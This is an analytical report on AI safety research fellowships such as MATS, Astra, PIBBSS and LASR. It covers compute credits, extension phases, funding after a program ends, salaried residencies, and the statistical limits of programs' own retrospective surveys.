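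Credits are less flexible than money. A fellow with only OpenAI credits can't pay for another company's models or rent GPUs elsewhere. OpenAI also promises its fellows "compute support", which may cover some of these costs, but doesn't give an amount. An organizer who receives donated credits should keep some cash too, especially for projects that compare models from several developers.

Outside researchers can apply for credits through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, but its timetable doesn't suit short fellowships. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and credits can take up to four weeks to arrive after a decision. A fellow who started a 12-week program on 19 January and applied that week would have to wait for the March review, and the credits might not arrive until the end of the program. The organizer or mentor would have to apply before the fellow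 arrived.

These credits work only on publicly available models, and OpenAI's usage policies still apply to safety research. The policies matter most for fellows who study cyberattacks or biological threats, because a realistic test can look like an attempt at misuse. These fellows should ask the developer what it permits before they begin, because losing access late in the program could end the project.

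When a developer releases its most capable model only to selected customers, extra credits don't give fellows access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise fellows an exception in their published terms, though either company could grant one for a particular project. Fellows should therefore choose a question they can answer with models they already have, and treat access to a restricted model as a possible addition.

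## Extension phases and the move into a job

When the main phase ends, a fellow can lose the stipend, desk and compute budget on the same day, often with a half-finished paper. Suppose a fellow in the example program needs two more months to finish the experiments and four months to find a job. If the fellow finishes the experiments before starting to apply, that means six months without pay. Applying immediately may shorten this gap, but the fellow then has to describe the research to employers before it has clear results.

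Programs and funders have several ways to help:

| Remedy | What the fellow gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Time, pay and some supervision to finish the research | Can postpone the job search |
| Grant | Money and freedom | No colleagues or supervision, and an uncertain wait |
| Career coaching | A plan, backup options, help with applications | No income |
| Introductions to employers | Contacts and sometimes a reference | Depends on who is hiring |
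| Salaried residency | A salary, benefits and an office for up to two years | Few places, mostly for people with a track record |

A fellow with a finished paper and no job interviews probably needs coaching and introductions more than another six months of research. A fellow whose job starts in September may only need money until then.

### What employers want to know

John Teichman's late-2025 interviews for MATS help explain why good fellows can struggle to get hired. Organizations have too few people to supervise newcomers, so they can't risk many hiring mistakes. They therefore rely heavily on people who have worked directly with the applicant. They learn more from a strong reference by a researcher they trust than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Some larger organizations had the capacity to grow but couldn't get more positions approved internally.

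Employers told Teichman that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only works well under close supervision. An extension gives the mentor more time to find out. But some employers wanted four-week work trials instead, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. Such a trial would produce little research, so it makes sense mainly for an employer who is about to hire.

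Programs could make an improvement with fewer resources by having mentors write a structured evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. At two hours per fellow, the mentors in the example program would spend 60 hours in total. The evaluations would have to include weaknesses, since employers already ignore academic references that describe every student as brilliant.

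Policy fellows may need something other than a research extension. Teichman's interviewees considered work inside a congressional office, government agency or think tank far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation. He interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical research, but an organizer with policy fellows should still consider paying for a placement instead.

### The spring 2024 extension at MATS

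MATS has published the most detailed public account of an extension phase. It accepted 36 of 50 applicants for a four-month extension in spring 2024. The previous extension had 26 fellows. Fellows had to find outside funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS provided research managers and access to offices, while mentors usually met with fellows less often than before.

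Fellows were very happy with the extension. Sara Price, a fellow, called it "actually the most valuable part of MATS" because it left more time to explore independently and work with people in other streams. But some felt isolated, and a third of fellows fell short of their research goals, while a third met them and a third exceeded them. The fellows advised future participants to find collaborators early and plan for times when their mentor was unavailable.

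About 75% of the 36 fellows published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. The retrospective gives two incompatible figures for peer-reviewed papers. Its summary says that conferences accepted work from 57% of those who published, which would be about 15 fellows. Later, it says that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper, which would be about 20 or 21. MATS doesn't explain the difference, so a safer estimate is that 40% to 60% of fellows had a peer-reviewed paper.

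About five months after the extension, MATS asked fellows what they were doing, and 18 responded. Of these, 11 (61%) worked full-time on AI safety, 4 (22%) did some safety-related work, and 3 (17%) had no job.

| Situation | Share reported | People out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| Doctorate | 22% | 4 |
| No job | 17% | 3 |
| Safety or other established organization | 6% or about 17% | 1 or 3 |
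| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| Co-founder of a safety organization, Decode Research | One person | 1 |

The retrospective is also inconsistent about jobs at existing organizations. The summary says that 6% worked at technical safety organizations, while a later passage says that about 17% found work at "established orgs". The table adds up to exactly 18 with three people in the row for established organizations, so the higher figure is probably right for that category. Perhaps only one of the three worked at a technical safety organization, which would explain the 6%.

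The 61% apparently includes people doing independent research, who may depend on a grant that is about to end, so it is not a job placement rate. In an earlier survey of 72 alumni from the first four programs, MATS found that 29% were doing independent research. One alumnus had applied for safety jobs for years and found it "too stressful" to live on short-term grants.

Most of the extension fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Several tried, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned this and succeeded. One person joined such a company, but in a technical role outside safety. Plans to enter academia worked out better, and two fellows started or continued a doctorate as they had intended. One fellow got a job at a safety organization and thought they probably would not have got it without MATS.

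Teichman's interviews suggest why the frontier labs were so difficult to join. The labs often assign the work of building safety methods into their products to engineers they already employ. This work requires years of software experience, and nobody can practice it outside the company. Fellows have a better chance at research jobs, particularly if they have a specialty such as evaluating language models. Four more months on a research paper may help them get a research job, but won't give a recent graduate the software experience that the engineering jobs require.

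It's unclear how much the extension itself improved anyone's prospects. The retrospective doesn't include outcomes for the 14 applicants MATS turned down. They would be an imperfect comparison group anyway, since MATS had judged their plans or funding to be weaker.

### How MATS explained the failures

MATS called the three cases of unemployment a partial failure of its offboarding, the help it gives fellows as they leave. It recognized that there were more researchers than safety jobs, a problem it couldn't fix alone. But it also found that some fellows had no good backup plan, lacked technical skills or research experience, or struggled to move from a supervised program into industry.

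Many fellows were already unsure about their careers before the extension ended. In a closing survey of 16 fellows, the median certainty about career plans was 6.5 out of 10, and about half of the fellows gave answers between 3 and 6. At least 60% were unsure which career direction to take, including whether to do a doctorate and whether to become a research engineer or a research scientist. Research managers could help with these decisions, but MATS had no established process for career planning.

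MATS considered several changes:

- identify fellows at risk early, such as those with visa problems, gaps in their skills or only one career plan
- offer regular career coaching throughout the extension
- help fellows prepare for job applications and develop backup plans
- match fellows with collaborators and set up groups of alumni who support each other
- add optional deadlines that line up with conferences, and more contact between fellows

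These address the problems MATS found, but coaching can't create more jobs. Coaching helps most when a fellow is applying for the wrong jobs. A coach who learns in the first month that a fellow is applying only to three frontier labs can ask what they will do if all three reject them. The fellow then has time to contact a professor, apply for a grant or learn a missing skill.

Fellows also wanted mentoring, research management and coaching to continue after the extension. MATS was unsure whether this would be worth the cost. Alumni groups that meet regularly would be much cheaper, though they can't replace someone who knows which organizations are hiring.

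### Six to twelve months, with funding from MATS

MATS still advertised a four-month extension for its seventh program, but fellows can now apply for six or twelve months. They no longer have to find their own funding, because MATS arranges a stipend, housing and compute.

MATS says the extension stipend is $7,680 a month, which is 20% more than in the main phase of the winter 2027 program. If MATS again counts four weeks as a month, a fellow receives $49,920 over 26 weeks. The extension usually starts about two weeks after the main phase, according to MATS, so most fellows no longer face a long gap in income.

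About 75% of MATS fellows continue into the extension phase, compared with 57% (36 of 63) in spring 2024. In advertisements for the autumn program, MATS said that over 80% of fellows receive an extension, but for the winter program it said that over 80% of those who apply do. The winter figure is consistent with the FAQ, which gives an acceptance rate of about 80% among applicants. If 75% of all fellows continue and MATS accepts 80% of applicants, about 94% of fellows must apply.

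The claim by MATS that the extension makes up about 60% of fellows' total time is easy to check for a 12-week main phase and a 26-week extension that 75% of fellows join:

extension share = (0.75 × 26) ÷ (12 + 0.75 × 26) = 19.5 ÷ 31.5 = 62%

The claim holds up under other extension and main-phase lengths. The extension would account for 76% of fellow-weeks if everyone who continued stayed for 12 months, and 66% if a six-month extension followed a 10-week main phase like the one in autumn 2026. These figures count weeks in the program, so they don't show how mentors divide their time. An organizer who copies this design should budget for the extension from the start, because it will take up most of the fellow-weeks the program pays for.

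Arranging funding centrally saves fellows from writing grant applications while they try to finish their research, but it removes the outside check that funders provided in 2024. Fellows MATS turns down can still apply for grants elsewhere.

### Grants for people who leave

The Long-Term Future Fund, whose grants paid for many of the 2024 extensions, is closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that this is partly because the fund's managers have other work they consider more valuable. They plan to distribute about three-quarters of the remaining money, or $2.8 million, to existing applicants and similar projects. Much of this will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders consider the same applications.

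The other $0.9 million will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds has set up with a new full-time team. Individuals can apply at any time, and EA Funds expects most grants to be below $150,000. EA Funds wants to answer quickly because people who can't get money in time may choose a safer option, such as a doctorate or a secure but less useful job. But it hasn't promised a response time, and it warns that decisions will be slower during the first few months.

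The new fund is small compared with the number of people leaving fellowships. Its seed grant of about $1 million would pay for 20 six-month grants of $50,000 if it funded nothing else, while about 90 fellows in a MATS cohort of 120 would continue into the extension. EA Funds hopes to raise much more, and other funders support individuals, but a small fellowship shouldn't assume that one fund will support all its best people.

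Lightcone Commons expects to distribute between $15 million and $25 million in its first round, with later rounds about every three months. Individuals are eligible, but a fellow whose program ends just after a round may have to wait months for the next one. Fellows should apply before the main phase ends, even if they have few results. An organizer could also keep a small reserve to lend or grant fellows two months of living costs while they wait.

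A grant suits someone who already has collaborators, a clear plan and a place to work, but is a poor fit for someone who needs daily contact with other people. One alumnus told MATS that independent research was "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and that connections from the program had made a great difference. Desk space in a hub office may be as useful to someone like this as a larger grant.

### Coaching and introductions at other programs

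In the same survey of early alumni, 46% said they would benefit from more connections to research collaborators, and 39% from job recommendations. MATS had held a career fair during each of the four programs, but this apparently wasn't enough, perhaps because fellows met employers before they had finished their research or knew which job they wanted.

Constellation says it has a "talent mobilization team" that helps Astra fellows find full-time jobs, and that it offers operational and financial support to those who start organizations. Job-search help makes little difference to founders, who are more likely to need someone to set up a bank account and handle hiring.

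Astra used to offer extensions only to some fellows. Constellation (2025) advertised a length of three to six months, and Opportunities for Youth (2025) described an extension of up to three months for high-performing fellows. The program now lasts about five months for everyone. This gives fellows more certainty, but Constellation has to commit to all of them before seeing their work.

A second fellowship can also bridge the gap between a first fellowship and a job. Constellation lists graduates of other AI safety fellowships among the people it wants for Astra's strategy work, and names ERA and Pivotal as examples of useful previous experience. A second fellowship can suit someone who has changed subject or needs a different mentor, but for others it may only delay the same job search by five months.

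Pivotal fellows can get an extension and career advice from their research managers, while LASR Labs relies more on the finished paper. LASR fellows therefore have less need for an extension to finish their research, but may still need money while they look for work.

PIBBSS started an affiliate program in January 2024 for researchers who want to continue. Feedback from that summer's fellowship still included requests for more structured support afterward, which PIBBSS planned to strengthen in 2025. One fellow from that cohort received a postdoctoral offer as a direct result of the program. PIBBSS recruits many people who already have academic careers, so introductions to sympathetic university departments may help them more than introductions to AI companies.

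PIBBSS and a partner organization, Iliad, also announced a six-week residency in mathematics and AI alignment for 2026. Its main aim was for participants to win philanthropic funding and continue their research, in new groups or within other projects. Six weeks is very short for developing new mathematics, but it may be long enough to write a credible proposal with an experienced mentor.

The most direct introduction to an employer is a fellowship that the employer runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, planned an eight-week fellowship with its technical governance team for 2026. In *Announcing*, yams, peterbarnett and colleagues (2025) explain that one of the main goals was to find full-time staff. The team would see fellows do the work, so it wouldn't have to rely on another mentor's reference. Fellows who weren't hired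 would still have a project to show other employers, though it might be closely tied to MIRI's agenda.

### A salaried residency

In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a Residency that lasts 6 to 24 months. Residents pursue their own research and receive $155,000 to $285,000 a year, plus benefits, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. Even the lowest salary is more than one and a half times what an extension fellow would receive in a year, though extension fellows also get housing. MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year and sets no fixed limit on their compute.

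MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes the three tracks:

| Track | Intended for | Length | Help with what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Experienced people moving into AI safety or changing focus | 6–24 months | Job leads, career advice and referral letters |
| Anchor | Independent researchers who want a long-term staff position | 1–2 years | A major review after 12 months |
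| Incubation | Founders of new research agendas or organizations | 6–24 months | A workshop on funding after the first block of work |

MATS says the Bridge track is for people who already have a research record, so most people who have just finished their first fellowship are not the intended residents. But it specifically includes MATS alumni who are temporarily unable to join a frontier lab. This could help someone who has an offer but no visa, or whose preferred team isn't hiring. Someone the labs rejected for lack of engineering experience might do better in an ordinary engineering job.

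MATS divides each residency into blocks, typically of 12 weeks. According to MATS's *How it works*, a panel reviews the evidence at the end of each block and advises on further support. Incubation applicants must also state what they will test in the first 90 days and what would make them stop. These reviews reduce the risk of paying for two years of work on an idea that failed in month three. Residents get another 4 to 8 weeks of light support after they finish.

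Applications for the winter 2027 intake close on 31 October 2026, and MATS plans to inform successful applicants by the end of the year. Fellows in the autumn 2026 cohort therefore have to apply five weeks into a 10-week program, before they have much to show. The next window opens in March 2027, three months after their main phase ends, and an extension could fill that gap.

MATS asks Residency applicants what they would do without a place. If a candidate already has a good job offer in AI safety, the Residency may add little, even if their research plan is strong. MATS also advises people whose main obstacle is money or compute to consider a grant. Before offering an extension, other fellowships could ask what the candidate would do without it and whether their main obstacle is money or compute.

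### Longer support or more fellows

An extension uses money that could pay for new fellows. Suppose 22 of the 30 fellows in the example program continue for 26 weeks. They use 572 fellow-weeks, enough for almost 48 new fellows in a 12-week main phase. At the rates MATS pays in winter 2027, the extension stipends cost about $1.1 million, which would cover the main-phase stipends of 57 new fellows.

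But new fellows need more of everything besides stipends. If each one meets with a mentor for an hour a week, 57 new fellows take 684 mentor hours over 12 weeks. If extension fellows need only half an hour a week, 22 of them take 286 hours over 26 weeks. The organizer also knows how well the continuing fellows work, but can't be sure about new applicants. When mentors are scarcer than money, the extension looks much better than it does from comparing stipends alone.

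The organizer can vary the length of extensions instead of giving everyone six months. If 10 of the 22 fellows need only eight weeks to finish a paper, and the other 12 get the full 26, the total falls to 392 fellow-weeks. The 180 weeks saved would be enough for 15 more main-phase places. Fellows with larger projects could start with three months and get the other three after a short review, as long as they hear the decision well before their money runs out.

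A long extension is most likely to hurt fellows who stop looking for jobs. A winter 2027 fellow who finishes the main phase on 10 April and starts a six-month extension two weeks later will be done in late October. If finding a job takes four months, the fellow should start applying in late June, only about nine weeks into the extension. Spending five hours a week on the search for those four months would take 85 hours, about 8% of the extension's working time.

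Waiting may also make some jobs harder to get. The organizations Teichman interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over more of that work, and expected research taste and judgment to become more valuable. An extension prepares fellows better for that market if they choose their next question and decide when to abandon it than if they spend six more months running a mentor's experiments.

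Organizers should also make it easy to leave early. A fellow who gets a suitable job offer in the second month of a six-month commitment should be able to accept it without losing all help with a nearly finished paper. The program could use the remaining stipend for someone else and let the fellow keep access to code and compute for a few weeks.

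## How well retrospectives test these choices

Most evidence on fellowship design comes from organizers' surveys of their own programs. Organizers ask fellows how satisfied they are and how much they have learned, ask mentors to rate the fellows, grade written work, and later check who has published or found a job. Many also ask what would have happened without the program. These measures help organizers spot problems, but they rarely show whether a particular feature was worth having.

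### What the common measures capture

Organizers usually measure satisfaction by asking fellows how likely they are to recommend the program, on a scale up to 10. They report the average answer or the net promoter score, which is the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below. Ten fellows who all answer 8 produce a net promoter score of 0, while five who answer 9 and five who answer 7 produce a score of +50, though the average is 8 in both cases.

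In a small group, one person can noticeably change the average rating or the net promoter score. In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors' ratings averaged 8.2 and their net promoter score was +37, which is consistent with 19 responses. One mentor gave a 2, which Rocket and colleagues suspect had little to do with the program's quality. Without that rating, the average would be about 8.5.

Self-rated skills are closer to what a training program tries to change. The same winter, fellows rated their technical skills 1.53 points higher at the end than at the start, and their understanding of how research could reduce AI risk 1.25 points higher. But some ratings fell, perhaps because fellows discovered how much they didn't know. The previous summer, Rocket and colleagues had asked fellows only at the end how much more their technical skills had improved than they would have elsewhere, and the average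 answer was 7.2 out of 10. Asking twice is probably better, but the change makes it impossible to compare the two cohorts on this measure.

Mentors have seen more researchers than fellows have, but they also chose these fellows and want them to do well. An unsigned analysis of selection and evaluation data from MATS (2026) suggests that mentors' ratings don't distinguish well between a fellow's different strengths. The analysis isn't on MATS's website, it's unclear whether MATS published it, and some of its conclusions contradict its tables, so its figures may be unreliable. In its section *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in mentors' ratings of domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission.

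Fellows who are good at one of these things may really be good at the others. Mentors may also let a general impression of a fellow influence every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. Either way, an organizer who adds a workshop on running experiments can't use the research execution rating to isolate the workshop's effect.

Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four MATS cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, although the program lengthened its main phase from 10 weeks to 12 during that time. The extra weeks may have made no difference, or mentors may compare fellows with others in the same cohort and expect more when everyone improves.

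*Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, reports that research plan grades had correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentor ratings in three cohorts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their correlations with later publications were between −0.04 and 0.08. Graders who don't know the fellows can judge written work more independently, and these graders may have measured something mentors don't, such as how well fellows explained the danger they wanted to reduce. The grades also depend on how much effort fellows put into the plan. In summer 2023, some fellows neglected it because they didn't want an extension or already had funding, and some mentors encouraged fellows to put their research first.

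Publications are easy for outsiders to check, but they take time. In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, 75% of the 20 respondents whose latest cohort was the extension after winter 2025 had published since the program, compared with 33% of the 18 respondents from the next extension. The second group had only just finished the main phase, so its lower rate doesn't mean the program had become worse.

Funders most want to know what would have happened without a program, but survey respondents can only imagine it. In MATS's survey of early alumni, 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Because this figure combines the two answers, it is consistent with a wide range of effects. If "possibly" means a 25% chance and "probably" means 75%, anywhere from about 20% to 59% of publications could have depended on MATS.

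It helps to ask fellows at the start what they would otherwise have done, before the program can influence their answers. At the start of MATS's winter 2023–24 program, 24% of fellows said they would otherwise have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. MATS also asked its early alumni whether the program had made any outcome worse, which can reveal drawbacks that few satisfaction surveys would. One said that writing a research proposal and preparing a talk had taken quite a bit of time from research. Another thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job.

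### Which features fellows value

The best comparison across features comes from winter 2023–24, when Rocket and colleagues asked fellows how much each part of MATS had contributed:

| Feature | Median fellow's answer |
|---|---|
| Mentorship | Significant part of the value |
| Office | Significant part of the value |
| Research management | Small part |
| Seminars | Small part |
| Workshops | Small part |
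| Strategy discussions | Small part |
| Connections outside the program | Small part |
| Community support | Small part |

Of the 61 fellows who answered, 38% chose mentorship as the most valuable feature and 15 chose no feature. Among the fellows who chose one, about half chose mentorship.

In the survey of early alumni, peers look at least as important as mentors. MATS reports that 82% of these alumni considered their peers a significant part of the value or the most valuable part, compared with 72% for mentorship. The two surveys could both be accurate. A few fellows may have had outstanding mentors while others had mentors with little time, and peers may have helped nearly everyone a fair amount. MATS found that the mentors who provided less value generally had very limited time or less mentoring experience. Alumni also had more time to see which contacts lasted.

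In summer 2023, 61% of MATS fellows said that at least half the program's value came from their mentor. Fellows who would otherwise have worked at an alignment organization tended to attribute more of the value to their mentor. Rocket and colleagues suggest that these fellows gained less from meeting people because they already knew some people in the field. Social events might therefore be more valuable in a program for complete newcomers than they were at MATS.

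These ratings cover a feature's total contribution, but organizers usually have to decide whether to provide a little more or less of it. If fellows already meet their mentors for three hours a week, a fourth hour may add little, even though mentorship as a whole is essential. The time a feature takes also matters. Seminars can be a small part of a program's value and still be worth attending because they take so little of fellows' time.

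### What changed between two MATS cohorts

Organizers often judge a change by comparing the new cohort with the previous one. Fellows in winter 2023–24 were slightly more satisfied than those in summer 2023, but MATS had changed much of the program in between:

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Stipend | $40 an hour | $30 an hour |
| Office | Next to Constellation | Lighthaven |
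| Individual support | Optional, confidential coaching | Research managers in touch with mentors |
| Course or discussions | Alignment 201 | Weekly strategy discussions |
| Guest seminars | 23 | 12 |
| Mentors new to MATS | 5 of 15 | 16 of 23 |
| Fellows who were students | 30% | 48% |
| Fully remote fellows | 10 of 60 | 5 of 63 |
| Average likelihood of recommending MATS | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Net promoter score | +69 | +74 |

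An organizer could credit the higher satisfaction to research managers, the longer program or the new office. But the program also paid fellows less, and the same figures would equally support the claim that lower pay raised satisfaction.

The fellows also change between cohorts, so if later cohorts write better papers, better training is only one possible reason. MATS had 429 applicants for winter 2023–24 and about 2,200 for summer 2026, so it could be choosing from a stronger pool. It also started using engineering tests in winter 2023–24, and 40% of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants.

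Selection can also hide a real relationship between test scores and later performance. In the unsigned analysis, engineering scores predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors rated them afterward. The test may be a poor guide to research ability, or the relationship may be hidden because mentors had already turned down many low-scoring applicants, and nobody knows how those applicants would have done.

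The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Only 46% of early alumni answered the MATS survey, and people who have left the field have less reason to reply. In the summer 2023 cohort, only 17 of the 60 fellows answered an optional question comparing MATS with how they would otherwise have spent the summer. All 17 said their time would have been less useful without MATS.

Organizers also have a stake in the results, since they use them to attract applicants and donors. Fellows may soften their criticism if staff can see who wrote it. At least some answers to MATS's summer survey were not anonymous, since staff could ask the fellow who valued coaching at $40,000 to confirm the figure. To their credit, Rocket and colleagues report many unflattering comments and left out one fellow's report of a 1,000% improvement in mental health, an extreme answer that favored the program.

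### What small numbers can show

In the follow-up to MATS's 2024 extension, three of 18 fellows had no job. The 95% confidence interval for the unemployment rate among fellows like these runs from roughly 4% to 41%, so an organizer can't tell from this result whether unemployment after the program is rare or common.

The interval is also valid only if the 18 respondents were a random sample of the extension's 36 fellows, but they chose whether to answer. The unemployment rate among all 36 could be anywhere from 8%, if everyone who didn't answer had a job, to 58%, if none of them did. Finding out whether the other 18 had jobs would be more useful than any statistical correction.

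Small differences in ratings are just as hard to detect. The number of people needed in each of two groups is approximately:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² ÷ difference²

The standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning the study would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. With an assumed standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a half-point difference on a ten-point scale requires about 141 people per group, or 282 in total, which is far more than most cohorts have.

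| People per group | Smallest difference the study can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 points |
| 30 | 1.1 points |
| 60 | 0.8 points |
| 141 | 0.5 points |
| 392 | 0.3 points |

MATS's satisfaction score rose by 0.3 points from summer to winter. If 60 people had answered each time, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −0.2 to +0.8, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

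If the example program gives 15 fellows a new kind of support and compares their satisfaction ratings with those of the other 15, it can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 points or more. But if the average rating is already 9.2 out of 10, it can rise by at most 0.8, so the program couldn't reliably detect even the largest possible improvement. Questions with more room for improvement, such as how many days a fellow lost to technical problems, would work better.

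Answers vary less on some questions than on others. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 1.5, detecting a half-point difference would take about 63 people per group. Organizers can estimate the standard deviation from their past surveys before deciding whether a test is worth running.

### How much outsiders have checked

Independent evaluation is rare. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programs, including MATS, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, SPAR, Astra and ERA. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and none had set its outcome measures before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims, and one had published its full cost per outcome.

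Thomas-Walters used AI to find the figures, then checked them against the programs' pages. The audit covered courses as well as fellowships and could only assess what programs had made public. LASR Labs, for example, had published its 90% placement figure in recruitment posts but had no retrospective or impact report. Its staff may know much more than they have published.

In comments on the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving, a funder, had carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but never shared them publicly. He said MATS was working on a new impact analysis and, in the meantime, quoted results from its 2024 alumni survey. The public evidence is therefore out of date. MATS's two fullest retrospectives cover cohorts of about 60 fellows, half the size of the one planned for summer 2026.

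AI Safety Camp is the only program in the audit that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Holton and Yagudin disclose links between Arb Research and the camp, and say that the organizers could comment on the report before publication. Holton investigated independently, and the report's low estimate of how many participants become researchers suggests that the organizers weren't simply paying for praise. Kidd believes the camp commissioned the assessment because it had trouble raising money, and that better-funded programs had less reason to commission one. If so, we can't judge a program as better or worse because it lacks a published assessment.

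Even a good study of fellows would not show whom employers would have hired instead. If a fellowship helps someone get a job that would otherwise have gone to an equally good candidate, the field gains little from the placement. Thomas-Walters found that none of the audited programs had published evidence on this. A program could start by asking employers who their next choice was and how long the position would have stayed empty.

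### Tests that programs could run

Random assignment is the most reliable way to test a feature, because it makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. Programs are reluctant to admit people at random. Kidd argues that time is short and that choosing even slightly weaker fellows could be harmful. But organizers can admit whoever they like and then randomize something smaller.

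For example, half the fellows could meet a research manager every week and the other half every two weeks, with extra help for anyone in difficulty. Blind graders could then compare the fellows' research plans. For discussion groups, the organizer could let fellows opt in, then draw lots to decide who attends in the first three weeks and who in the next three. A survey at the end of week three would compare fellows who had attended with those who had also opted in but were still waiting. Fellows who share a mentor should usually be assigned to the same group, since they will pass on what they learn, though this reduces the number of independent comparisons.

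MATS could collect the 282 responses needed to detect a half-point difference within a year. Three cohorts of 120 would give 360 fellows, and if 80% answered, it would have 288 responses. Smaller programs would have to combine several cohorts or run the same test together.

A program with 30 fellows could also compare each fellow's ratings under two meeting schedules. Half would start with weekly meetings and switch to meetings every two weeks halfway through, while the others did the reverse. If the difference between a fellow's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1, about 31 fellows would be enough to detect a half-point effect. This design works for support whose benefits fade quickly, such as help with planning the week, but not for a course, because fellows can't unlearn the material before the second half.

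To measure the effect of the whole program, Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff. These applicants should be very similar, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff would probably come from the program. Organizers could use mostly public information to check 18 months later who works full-time on AI safety and who has published. They would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

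MATS doesn't have one clean cutoff. For summer 2026, about 600 applicants to its empirical track advanced to the stage where mentors could rank them, but mentors almost never ranked those with the lowest scores. A study of applicants just above and below 600th place would therefore mostly compare two groups of rejected applicants. The roughly 63 people on the waiting list are a better comparison group, particularly if the study matches them with the lowest-ranked fellows in the same streams.

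If 75% of the fellows and 50% of the near misses later worked in AI safety, the study would need about 55 people in each group to detect the difference. If 60% of the near misses did, it would need about 149 in each group. Some near misses would have joined another fellowship, so the result would measure the advantage of MATS over people's next-best option. It would also provide little evidence about the strongest fellows, who were never close to rejection but may account for much of the program's impact.

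Kidd says MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety sooner. In that case, the study should also record how many months each person took to find a first job. A program that brings someone into the field a year earlier could be valuable even if almost everyone enters it eventually.

Shared survey questions would make these choices easier to test. Even MATS changed what it asked mentors between its two 2023 cohorts. It first asked how strongly they supported the research continuing, then whether the fellow should receive further support. Both averages were 8.1, but they aren't comparable, because a mentor could admire a fellow and still want to drop the project. Programs could agree on five or six questions, including how many hours fellows spend with a mentor each week and what they would do without the fellowship, and ask them at the same points with the same wording. They should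 also publish how many people they asked, how many answered and how widely the answers varied. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how the organizations it funds track their results. As a major funder, it could make some of these questions a condition of its grants.
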